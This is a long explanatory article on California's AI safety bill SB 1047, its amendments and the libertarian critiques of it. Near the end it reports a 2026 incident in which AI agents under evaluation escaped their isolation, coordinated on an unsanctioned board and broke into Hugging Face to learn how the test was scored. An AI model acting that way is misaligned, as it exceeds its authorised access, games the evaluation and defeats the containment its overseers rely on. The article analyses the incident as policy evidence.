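# Libertarian and free-market critiques of California's SB 1047

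## What SB 1047 required, how it changed, and who opposed it

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill introduced on 7 February 2024 by State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. It would have required companies that build the largest and most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophes, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon made with a model's help or a crippling cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, all advocacy groups, sponsored the bill. Both houses passed it at the end of August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it sorted models by size and cost rather than by the risk of their use.

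Much of the case against the bill came from free-market critics, meaning opponents who argued from limited government, competition or the freedom to innovate, though others opposed it too. The bill kept changing as they criticized it, and the legislature amended it ten times in seven months.

### Compute, fine-tuning and open weights

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights. Computers train a model by adjusting these numbers little by little while processing data. Engineers measure the scale of training by the total number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOPs), and this total is the model's training compute. SB 1047's main threshold was 10^26 operations. The smallest installation that the bill counted as a "computing cluster" could perform 10^20 operations a second, so it would need about eleven and a half days at full speed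 to reach that threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, put the most advanced models of the day at roughly a tenth of the threshold.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data. It can give a model a speciality or remove a behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, and it takes very little compute. The committee cited a leaked estimate, which it warned might be unreliable, that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or word fragments. It compared this with OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour begins to shift after 50 to 100 examples, which is about 200,000 tokens, or some 65 million times fewer. Someone can therefore change what a model will do without anything like the resources of the company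 that built it.

Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The original developer has no practical way to monitor those copies or switch them off. Much of the dispute over SB 1047 is about what the law can fairly require of a developer who has given up that control.

### The duties in the final text

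The enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which both houses passed and sent to the governor, imposed duties on developers of "covered models". Until 2027, a covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. A copy fine-tuned with less compute, but for more than $10 million, counted as a "covered model derivative" of the original, as did unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. Neither fine-tuning clause covered fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million.

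SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes that a model commits with limited human oversight, if either caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It included other grave harms of comparable severity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

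Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out protections that would satisfy the duty of reasonable care, a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down. The protocol's requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to check. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of following the protocol, publish a copy, and send that copy to the state's Attorney General. It could redact the copy only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information.

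Before release, or any use beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm, and keep records of its tests detailed enough for others to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make the model's actions traceable to the model. The bill's strictest requirement was that the developer could not release a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

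Each year the developer had to review the protocol and its safeguards. From 2026, it also had to hire an outside auditor each year and publish a redacted audit report. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign an annual statement of compliance for the Attorney General, with the first due within 30 days of the model's release. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

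The Attorney General could sue over violations. Civil penalties for developers ran up to 10 percent of the model's training compute cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model just over the bill's cost threshold, the maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A court could also grant injunctions and award damages. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the court would consider the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks, though none of these factors was conclusive.

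The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model. It protected employees from retaliation if they told the state about dangers. If the legislature provided funding, a consortium would plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

### How the text changed

The bill Wiener introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), worked differently. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out "hazardous capabilities" and so make a "positive safety determination". If it could, it was exempt from most of the other duties; otherwise it could still train the model but had to take precautions. In April the determination became optional and was renamed the limited duty exemption.

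The table tracks five disputed points across the bill's versions. The dates come from LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), and the contents come from the bill texts, the two committees' analyses, and the official digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). The second analysis is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), written for a hearing on 2 April.

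| Version | Perjury | State regulator | Thresholds | Shutdown | Standard of care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced 7 February | Developer certifies a positive safety determination under penalty of perjury | Frontier Model Division, in the Department of Technology | More than 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance; no dollar floor | All copies and derivatives in the "custody, control, or possession of a person" | To escape most duties, "reasonably exclude the possibility" of hazardous capability |
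| Senate amendments, 20 March to 16 May | March: safe harbour for good-faith errors reported in time. By 30 April: annual compliance certificate also under perjury | Same Division | March: still 10^26 or similar performance | Duty kept | Same test; exemption optional from 16 April |
| 5 June | Kept for exemption and compliance certificates | Same Division | 10^26 operations and more than $100 million; fine-tuning above 25% of the original compute makes a separate model | Copies held by the developer or a cluster operator; models under standard, non-negotiated licences excluded | "Reasonable assurance", which did not mean full or practical certainty |
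| 20 June | Exemption gone; compliance certificate still under perjury | Division moves to the Government Operations Agency, under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models | 10^26 and $100 million; 3×10^25 for fine-tuning; Division may reset the compute figures from 2027 | Training, the covered model, and derivatives the developer controls | Reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk of critical harm |
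| 3 July | Kept | Board and Division kept; yearly outside audits from 2028 | No change in the digest | No change in the digest | No change in the digest |
| 19 and 22 August; enrolled 3 September | Removed; a signed statement of compliance instead | Division removed; agency writes rules, nine-member board approves them; audits from 2026 | 10^26 and $100 million; 3×10^25 and $10 million for fine-tuning; agency may reset the compute figures from 2027 | Training, and the models and derivatives the developer controls | Reasonable care |

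Some changes went against the critics. Amendments expanded the perjury clause in the spring, then removed it in August. The 20 June text removed an exemption that some developers might have used, and the August text moved the first audits two years earlier. But the enrolled text was milder than the February bill on perjury, the regulator, the shutdown and the standard of care. The versions up to June also required developers and cluster operators to publish uniform price schedules, a direct intervention in the market, but the enrolled text did not.

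SB 1047 was amended several times, so each criticism has to be read against the version it addressed. The California Chamber of Commerce, for example, complained that the limited duty exemption put developers in a catch-22, because they had to know what a model could do before training it but could not find out without training it. The complaint had merit against the 5 June text, though the Chamber overreached in concluding that the bill stopped companies from training frontier models altogether. A developer without the exemption could still train a model by following the bill's precautions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that the timing was confusing and removed the exemption, so the complaint no longer applied to the August text.

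Supporters also described the bill inaccurately. In the spring, Wiener answered worries about innovation by saying, in a statement that CalMatters reproduces, that the duties applied only to developers of models "today costing in excess of $100 million dollars". This was a fair description of the market in 2024, but the bill at that point set no minimum cost and also covered any model with performance similar to one above the compute threshold. As computing got cheaper, the law would have applied to cheaper models. A minimum cost was in the text by 5 June.

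The Senate Judiciary Committee used the phrase "kill switch" in its neutral summary of the March version of the bill, before opponents used it as a pejorative for the shutdown requirement.

### The votes

The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, with seven senators not voting (LegiScan, *Votes*, 2024). The Assembly's privacy committee approved it 8–0 on 18 June, and the next committee approved it 9–1 on 2 July.

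The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by a final vote of 48–16, though some press accounts give the vote as 41–9. The roll call in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists 48 members voting yes, including the Republicans Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis. The lower figure is probably a count from the moment the bill passed, since 41 is a bare majority in the 80-seat chamber and Assembly rules allow members to add their votes after the presiding officer has announced a result. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30–9.

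Senate votes against the bill rose from one in May to nine in August, although the August amendments had given opponents much of what they had asked for. Lobbying against the bill had grown much more intense over the summer.

### Who opposed the bill

The think tanks made most of the arguments from principle. The R Street Institute in Washington favours free markets and limited government. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University is a market-oriented research centre, and the International Center for Law and Economics applies economic analysis to regulation, of which it is usually sceptical. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) takes no institutional positions, so its scholars wrote for themselves. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) opposed the bill as a threat to innovation, but it also favours an active industrial policy, which few libertarians would accept.

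Investors had both financial and principled reasons to oppose the bill. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is one of the largest venture capital firms in Silicon Valley, Y Combinator funds and trains very young startups, and the National Venture Capital Association represents the industry in Washington. They were concerned about companies that hoped to build on other people's models or eventually develop large models themselves.

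The first opponents were trade groups. CalMatters lists nine opponents for the Senate hearing of 2 April, all business associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, the Software and Information Industry Association and the Association of National Advertisers. In a joint letter, they spoke respectfully of President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of potentially dangerous models to share their safety tests with the federal government, and objected that California was adding a "patchwork of inconsistent AI regulations" on top. This was not a libertarian argument, because it concerned which government should regulate AI and left room for a good deal of regulation.

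The Chamber of Progress, also on the April list, is a centre-left technology industry group. In its letter, it praised CalCompute, a publicly owned computing service, but argued that the bill's lighter treatment of derivative models would entrench the biggest incumbents. A free-market critic could agree with the argument about incumbents but would object strongly to the praise for CalCompute.

Open-source developers and academic researchers also opposed the bill. They included Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai; the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica; the Stanford professors Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng; and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models. They wanted to protect the freedom to share and study models. The free-market critics agreed with them on that point, but many of the developers and researchers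 did not object to regulation itself. Ng, for example, wanted rules aimed at particular abuses such as deepfake pornography. OpenAI opposed the bill too, although it did not release the weights of its leading models.

SB 1047 also drew opposition from outside libertarian circles. Nine California Democrats in the US House of Representatives opposed it: Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren, Scott Peters and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker. Their opposition matters for judging how much the free-market case achieved, because a Democratic governor deciding whether to sign a Democratic senator's bill had reasons to listen to them that he did not have for listening to R Street or Mercatus.

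### Three letters

Three letters come up repeatedly in the dispute, and the table of versions shows which text of the bill was current when each appeared. The earliest is a joint letter from a coalition of opponents in June 2024. New versions of the bill came out on June 5 and June 20. The June 20 version removed the limited duty exemption and rewrote the shutdown clause, so the letter's claims need checking against both versions.

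Wiener replied to his venture capital critics, a16z and Y Combinator, on 1 July, two days before the next amendments. He was defending the 20 June text, which still included the perjury clause, the Frontier Model Division and the "reasonable assurance" standard.

On 2 August a16z answered him, addressing the 3 July version of the bill. Within three weeks the legislature had removed all three of those features.

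## Requiring precautions before harm: the objection from permissionless innovation

The free-market critics took much of their vocabulary from Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute who had earlier worked at the Mercatus Center. In his short book *Permissionless Innovation* (Mercatus, 2014), Thierer asked whether inventors should need official approval before they develop and release a new technology. Under permissionless innovation, people may experiment by default unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society, and the law deals with problems if they appear. Under the precautionary principle, as Thierer defines it, the government restricts or forbids an innovation until its developers prove that it will cause no harm. Thierer wants the burden of proof to fall on whoever proposes the restriction.

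Thierer's main argument is that precautionary rules can prevent useful inventions, and that this loss is hard to see because people don't miss what was never built. Until 1989 the rules of the early internet prohibited commercial use, and a 1982 MIT handbook warned students that sending email for profit was illegal. He writes that the officials behind those rules probably meant well but could not imagine the online shops, search engines and social networks that followed once the rules were lifted. He also argues that people learn by trial and error, that they usually adapt to unsettling inventions, and that social norms and the courts correct most problems better than rules written in advance.

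Caution can also lead to deaths. *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's 1988 argument that a society unwilling to risk new errors also gives up chances to reduce old dangers. If AI would speed up the discovery of medicines, a rule that delays AI leaves some patients without treatments they would otherwise have had.

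Thierer's book gives two different standards for making an exception to permissionless innovation. One is a "compelling case" that an invention will do serious harm, which could rest on a forecast, laboratory tests or expert judgement. The other is clear evidence of "actual, not merely hypothetical, harm", which no forecast could provide. Much of the quarrel over SB 1047 was about whether supporters' forecast of catastrophe, some of which came from the people building the models, was enough to justify the bill.

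Advocates of precaution would also dispute Thierer's definition of their principle. Rosner and Bakir, in *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, describe it more mildly, as considering future harms and acting before full certainty is available, and they accuse some policymakers of presenting all such caution as Luddism. Thierer partly conceded this in *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), writing that the principle comes in many varieties and is not always as rigid as its critics suggest. A Hawaii bill that Reason discussed alongside SB 1047 was an example of the rigid variety, and was broader than SB 1047 ever was. It called for developers to prove their systems safe, and for regulation even where the evidence of risk was speculative.

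### Regulating uses rather than capabilities

*Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (Thierer, 2023) applies the two principles to AI and argues that precaution treats algorithms as guilty until proven innocent. Thierer's *The Most Important Principle for AI Regulation*, published by the R Street Institute, draws from this the practical rule that the law should govern what AI systems do, not how developers build them.

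A regulator who inspects data sets, models and computers in advance has to guess what people will later do with a general-purpose tool, and each inspection gives officials another chance to delay or block it. Actual results are easier to judge, and existing agencies and courts already judge them. The Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices that use AI. In February 2023 the highway safety regulator made Tesla recall its self-driving software in more than 300,000 cars. Injured people can sue for negligence or for a defective product. Thierer points out that America never had a Federal Computer Commission, yet nobody thinks computers operate outside the law. After the veto of SB 1047, the R Street Institute repeated the argument against the bill, saying it had treated the mere creation of powerful computing systems as dangerous.

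Thierer's examples do not all support his rule. The Food and Drug Administration must approve many medical devices before anyone may sell them, which is a stricter precaution than anything in SB 1047's final text. But the agency reviews a device for a particular use, so it can ask whether the device diagnoses a disease correctly. There is no equally definite question to ask about a model that writes poems, computer code and laboratory instructions. This difficulty supports Thierer's doubt that officials can regulate such a model well, but it is also a reason to doubt that agencies with authority over cars, drugs or aircraft will catch dangers that are not specific to any industry.

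SB 1047 used computing power and cost to decide which developers had duties, and it regulated their procedures, as Thierer objected. But those procedures were meant to prevent a short list of catastrophic outcomes, so the bill did not fall cleanly on one side of the line. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary strongly critical of the bill's opponents, treats the choice between regulating models and regulating uses as a real disagreement rather than a misreading.

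Dean Ball, a research fellow at Mercatus and one of the bill's earliest critics, made this objection with a thought experiment in *SB 1047 is Amended* (2024), an essay about the August text. He imagined a law passed in 1984, around the launch of the Macintosh, that made computer manufacturers legally responsible for any major harm people did with their machines. He argued that the computer industry would have developed very differently, and that everyone knows it would have been worse.

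Most readers will agree with Ball about 1984, but his imaginary law was harsher than SB 1047. It made the manufacturer liable for any major harm, however careful the company had been. SB 1047's final text required only reasonable care, and only against catastrophic harms from very expensive models. Ball feared that courts would turn reasonable care into something close to liability regardless of fault. The Macintosh example doesn't support that fear, because it doesn't show how judges and juries would behave.

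Ball also said what would change his mind, which few people on either side did. He allowed that AI might prove to be nothing like the personal computer, and that models might become too dangerous to release without mandatory testing. In that case, he wrote, something like the amended SB 1047 would be among the lightest ways to deal with the danger. But he did not believe this was true in August 2024, and he thought public policy "should react to known facts". He therefore objected to acting early on uncertain evidence, rather than to all mandatory precautions.

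### How the safety determination worked

In *California's Effort to Strangle AI* (2024), which he wrote in the week of the bill's introduction, Ball identified the "positive safety determination" as the precautionary principle in legal form. The procedure is easiest to follow in the California Legislature's April markup, which prints the old and new wording together:

1. Before training a covered model, the developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. This meant an ability to help cause a catastrophe, such as a mass-casualty weapon attack, that would be significantly harder to cause without the model. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and allow for later changes to the model, including fine-tuning by experts who were trying to bring the capability out.
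2. Since the model did not yet exist, the developer could reason by comparison. It could point to a model outside the bill's scope that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or to one that already had a positive determination. The new model had to score lower on all the relevant benchmarks, or standard tests, and have no greater general capability.
3. A developer that made the determination certified its reasons to the state under penalty of perjury and escaped most of the other duties.
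4. A developer that could not make it could still train the model. First it had to secure the model against theft and misuse, prepare a way to shut it down, implement guidance from government and industry, and write a safety and security protocol. It also had to refrain from training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.
5. After training, the developer tested the model and could make the determination then. If the tests did not support one, it needed safeguards before release, and had to refrain from releasing the model while an unreasonable risk remained.

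The comparison in step 2 answers part of the complaint that nobody can assess a model before it exists. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that once one developer had done the work for a given level of capability, others could rely on it for weaker models. Ball accepted that developers can predict benchmark scores fairly well before training, but he worried that particular abilities sometimes emerge unexpectedly and that benchmark scores do not reveal them. The comparison was also no use for a model at the front of the field, because there was no stronger model to compare it with.

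In April, the determination became the optional limited duty exemption, so a developer could ignore it and accept the other duties. The 5 June text made the comparison easier to meet by also allowing a model to qualify if it was equal in general capability to a safe one.

The exemption was removed two weeks later. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found the timing confusing and saw little sense in exempting some covered models altogether, since the bill was based on the premise that models above a certain size were risky. Critics had attacked the exemption as the bill's most precautionary feature. Without it, every developer of a covered model faced the full set of duties.

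### Did developers have to guarantee safety?

The free-market coalition made its best-known claim in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, where the signatories said the limited duty exemption would make developers, even before training, "guarantee that their models cannot be misused for various harmful purposes". The letter mentions both the exemption and the $100 million cost threshold, which appeared together only in the 5 June text.

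That text shows that the claim is wrong. The exemption was optional, so a developer that did not want it did not have to meet its conditions. To qualify, a developer had to provide "reasonable assurance", and the California Legislature specified in the definitions that this did not mean full or even practical certainty. The "various harmful purposes" were catastrophes, not misuse in general.

The coalition had a stronger argument about timing. Even a developer that did not claim the exemption had to write a protocol before training, and the protocol had to give reasonable assurance that the finished model would not create an unreasonable risk. The developer therefore had to predict some things about a model that did not yet exist, although it could plan to test the model later and add safeguards.

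The word "guarantee" fits earlier versions of the bill somewhat better. Their test was demanding, since a developer passed only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model may even come close to a dangerous ability. Ball illustrated the difficulty by having GPT-4 write an email asking the staff of a wastewater plant to reset their passwords. An honest IT director might send that email, but so might an attacker who had added a malicious link, and no developer could rule out every such use. Still, the February text did not demand a guarantee, because a developer that failed the test could train its model under the precautions in step 4. Ball acknowledged this option in February, while complaining that such models would exist under the state's control. He left it out of a shorter summary on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from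 my email)*, which described the bill's "basic mechanism" as a guarantee under penalty of perjury.

By August, the claim no longer had any basis in the bill. The final text required developers to take reasonable care, and a developer can do that and still be wrong. The ban on release did not mention care, but it applied only when the risk was unreasonable, so a model did not have to be free of risk.

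Some critics kept describing provisions that were no longer in the bill. When it was already on Newsom's desk, law professor Jess Miers wrote in *SB 1047: California's Recipe For AI Stagnation* (2024) that developers must first decide whether they can make a positive safety determination, a step the legislature had removed in June.

Researchers at Caltech had called it virtually impossible to certify every possible use of a model as safe, but the bill never required this. It required only reasonable assurance. Brookings suggests that such exaggeration had consequences, and it probably helped critics persuade the legislature to replace that standard with reasonable care, which Brookings judges to be less rigorous but legally more predictable.

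### The free speech objection

Some opponents argued that the bill would violate the First Amendment. In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the trade group Chamber of Progress called it an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts are especially suspicious of such rules. The speech in question was computer code, and Miers cited *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case in which courts found that export controls on encryption code violated the First Amendment. In his column *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, AEI scholar Rinehart (2024) raised the same objection to the shutdown requirement and complained that the bill's supporters were ignoring it.

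*Bernstein* is an imperfect match for SB 1047 because the export rules in that case required programmers to get a licence before publishing encryption code. Under SB 1047, developers did not need official approval to train or release a model. The Assembly committee emphasised this in June, when it denied that the bill created a licensing regime. But its own amendments came closer to one than this denial suggests, because from 2028 they would have required developers to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. The final text instead required annual audits, which did not have to be completed before release.

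The objection has more force against the bill's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. The ban appears in the enrolled text, reproduced in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. Earlier versions required developers to "refrain" from such releases. The Assembly committee thought this might oblige them only to try, so it substituted a plain prohibition. A court could have enforced the prohibition with an injunction. If a model counts as speech, an order not to publish it is a classic prior restraint.

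It is unclear whether model weights are speech, and because SB 1047 was vetoed, no court had to decide. Judges have protected source code partly because it can explain a method to another programmer. A file of weights is a list of numbers that nobody reads, and California would have argued that it was regulating what the model could do, not what its developer wished to express. A judge might have accepted that argument for a model on a company's own servers but hesitated if the developer wanted to publish the weights for research.

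Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor and prominent supporter of the bill, was as careless on this point as the critics. In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, Lessig (2024) wrote that the bill did nothing to restrict access to models and only required developers to adopt safety protocols, even though its text contained the release ban.

### Irreversible harm and the demand for evidence

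Trial and error is a good way to learn when people can correct the error, but a poor way to learn about an engineered disease or model weights that thousands of people have already copied. The Assembly committee quoted the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which argued that rules written after concrete harm would almost certainly come too late. Lawmakers work slowly, AI develops quickly, and nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) later recalled that even Newsom, while vetoing the bill, agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe.

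Lessig replied to members of Congress who had objected that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Nobody had claimed that there was, he said, since the purpose of the bill was to prevent them. Bioengineering has not caused mass casualties either, and few people think this is a reason to leave it unregulated. He added that the companies the bill was likely to cover believed, or said they believed, that their models might soon pose such risks.

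This is a good answer to anyone who wants to see a catastrophe first, but a weaker one to Ball, because a known fact does not have to be a disaster. A laboratory test in which a model helped amateurs make a pathogen would qualify, and so would a serious accident short of catastrophe. Ball refused to accept the warnings of eminent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton as sufficient. That view of expert opinion is defensible, but it leaves open how much evidence would be enough.

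One problem with precaution is that a large enough catastrophe seems to justify any expense. Rinehart quoted a blog commenter who applied a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, which says a person should take a precaution if its burden, B, is smaller than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. If the loss is the whole world economy, at $100 trillion, and the probability is 10 percent, B can be as high as $10 trillion, so no company could ever have taken enough precautions.

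Rinehart called the result absurd, and the commenter doubted that the question would reach a court in this form. The calculation also depends on the precaution removing the entire danger. If a safety test reduced a 10 percent risk by a thousandth, the formula would justify spending $10 billion on the test, which is far less than $10 trillion but still a hundred times the bill's cost threshold for a covered model. So the critics had reason to fear that talk of extinction would overwhelm any discussion of costs. SB 1047 limited the problem by naming smaller harms, starting at $500 million of damage, for which a developer could make an ordinary estimate.

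### Science fiction and the Hugging Face break-in

In his email to Marginal Revolution, Ball called parts of the bill "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". He was referring to models that commit crimes on their own and model weights that "escape" from data centres. He put the damage from these crimes at tens of millions of dollars, although the bill's figure was $500 million. Other critics used milder language. R Street wrote of hypothetical harms, and Rinehart said the assumption that advanced models would pose a threat was highly contested.

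In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Agents are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, and these were taking part in a test of their hacking skills. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

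Models broke into another organisation's computers, which is very close to what Ball had called science fiction about two years earlier. A human who did the same would be committing a crime. The agents also cooperated in large numbers and got past the separation meant to contain them. The bill's authors were right on this part of the charge, and Ball was wrong. The incident is not evidence for his other example, the escape of a model's weights.

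The break-in also fell far short of a critical harm. For a crime committed by a model to count, the bill required mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and nothing known about the break-in approaches either. Hugging Face is important to AI developers, but it would be a stretch to call it critical infrastructure, which the bill defined as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on the state's security, economy or public health. The agents attacked a website to learn how a test was scored, which is very different from trying to hurt people. The break-in does show that models can take serious unauthorised actions that their developer failed to prevent, but whether such behaviour will lead to catastrophe is still a matter of forecasting.

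SB 1047 might not have prevented the break-in. The release ban did not apply to models that a developer was using only for training or reasonable evaluation, and these agents were being evaluated. The duties that began before training, such as cybersecurity and the safety protocol, would have applied if the models were above the bill's thresholds. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in to the Attorney General within 72 hours, as an incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

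Thierer's preferred remedy, legal action after the event, was available without SB 1047. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). A lawsuit is a reasonable remedy for a break-in at a website but would be a poor one for an attack that killed thousands of people.

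Thierer's published views changed little between the veto and the break-in. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, Thierer (2025) urged Congress to impose a moratorium to prevent premature regulation of AI. In the same month he, Ball and the free-speech advocate Greg Lukianoff published an article on how state AI rules threaten innovation and free speech. Thierer (2022), a regularly updated page of his work, lists the article. When Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft federal AI bill with broad new mandates and liability, Thierer wrote that it "must be wholly rejected". The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* quotes him with approval.

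Ball moved further, though more on transparency than on the danger itself. After the veto he said on a podcast from Lawfare, a law and national security publication, that openness about safety plans was one of the bill's good ideas. In 2025 he welcomed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor bill, which required large developers to publish safety reports, calling it a "victory for reasonable voices" in TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. But in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that focuses on global risks, he still thought a superintelligent AI was fairly unlikely to become an enemy of humanity, mainly because of the incentives it would face. He gave that interview before the agents attacked Hugging Face, so we cannot tell from it whether he would count the attack among the known facts he had asked for.

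## The claim that developers could go to jail

In June 2024, Y Combinator and about 140 AI startups signed a letter to the California Assembly opposing SB 1047. They wrote that because the bill attached a penalty of perjury to what developers told the state, developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* quotes the passage, in which the signatories also argue that responsibility for misuse belongs to the people who abuse a model. According to Politico's newsletter *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (21 June 2024), the signatories reasoned that any misuse of their software could send developers to jail, because they would have to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying with the safety standards.

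Two days earlier, a16z had published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview with one of its partners, Midha (2024). The interviewer warned that the bill would create "civil and in some cases criminal liability" for model developers. This claim is milder, because "in some cases" could mean only cases of lying. The introduction to the interview described the perjury clause fairly, saying that a developer could go to jail for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the state. But Midha ignored that condition in his answer, which was close to Y Combinator's version. He attacked the idea of criminal liability "when downstream users do something bad", and said that no rational founder or academic would risk jail to advance the technology.

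### What the officer had to certify

The 5 June text, current when a16z published the interview, required certifications under penalty of perjury at three points. A developer that claimed the limited duty exemption before training had to certify its reasons. One that had not claimed it by then had to test the model after training, certify whether the exemption applied, and give its test methods and results. If the exemption did not apply, the developer also had to certify each year that it was complying with the bill.

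The 20 June amendments abolished the exemption and the certificates that went with it, but kept the annual one. Fortune (2024) still described it as a certification "under penalty of perjury" on 15 July. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign it. According to the amended text that the California Legislature printed with its June committee analysis, the certificate had to contain at least:

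- the nature and magnitude of the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause or enable, and the outcome of the developer's own assessment;
- an assessment of the risk that the safety and security protocol would fail to prevent those harms even if the developer followed it;
- a description of how the signing officer had checked compliance, including the materials reviewed and the tests performed.

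The last item records what the officer has already done, so an officer who described tests that never took place would be lying. The other two are mostly judgements about what a model might do, although the outcome of the assessment is a fact about the past. Both sides tended to discuss the certificate as if all three items were the same kind of statement.

Y Combinator's phrase "AI software developers" also made it unclear who was at risk. In the bill, a developer was normally the company that trained the model. A senior executive signed the annual certificate, not the programmers who built the model or those at other firms who used it.

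### Why a mistaken forecast is not perjury

In California, a person commits perjury by willfully stating something important under oath, or under penalty of perjury, while knowing it is false. The Chamber of Progress, arguing against the bill, pointed out that the sentence can be up to four years.

Whether an officer commits perjury depends on what the officer knew when signing the certification, not on what users do later. Suppose an officer certifies in January, after honest tests, that a model is unlikely to help anyone attack the power grid, and in June criminals use it to black out a city. The company might face a civil lawsuit, but the officer did not lie. If the tests had shown the model planning such an attack and the officer certified that they had not, that would be perjury even if no attack ever took place.

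Wiener (2024) made the same point on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, calling the jail claim "categorically false" and a scare tactic. He compared the certificate to a driver's licence application or a tax return, on which people also risk prosecution if they lie. He wrote that perjury does not include honest mistakes, incorrect predictions about a model's performance, or harms the model causes.

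He was right about the law, with one qualification. Section 125 of California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement that the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to one the speaker knows to be false. An executive who flatly declared a model harmless with no idea whether it was would therefore have been taking a risk. But the bill asked for an assessment, which an executive could honestly give as an opinion that stated its uncertainties.

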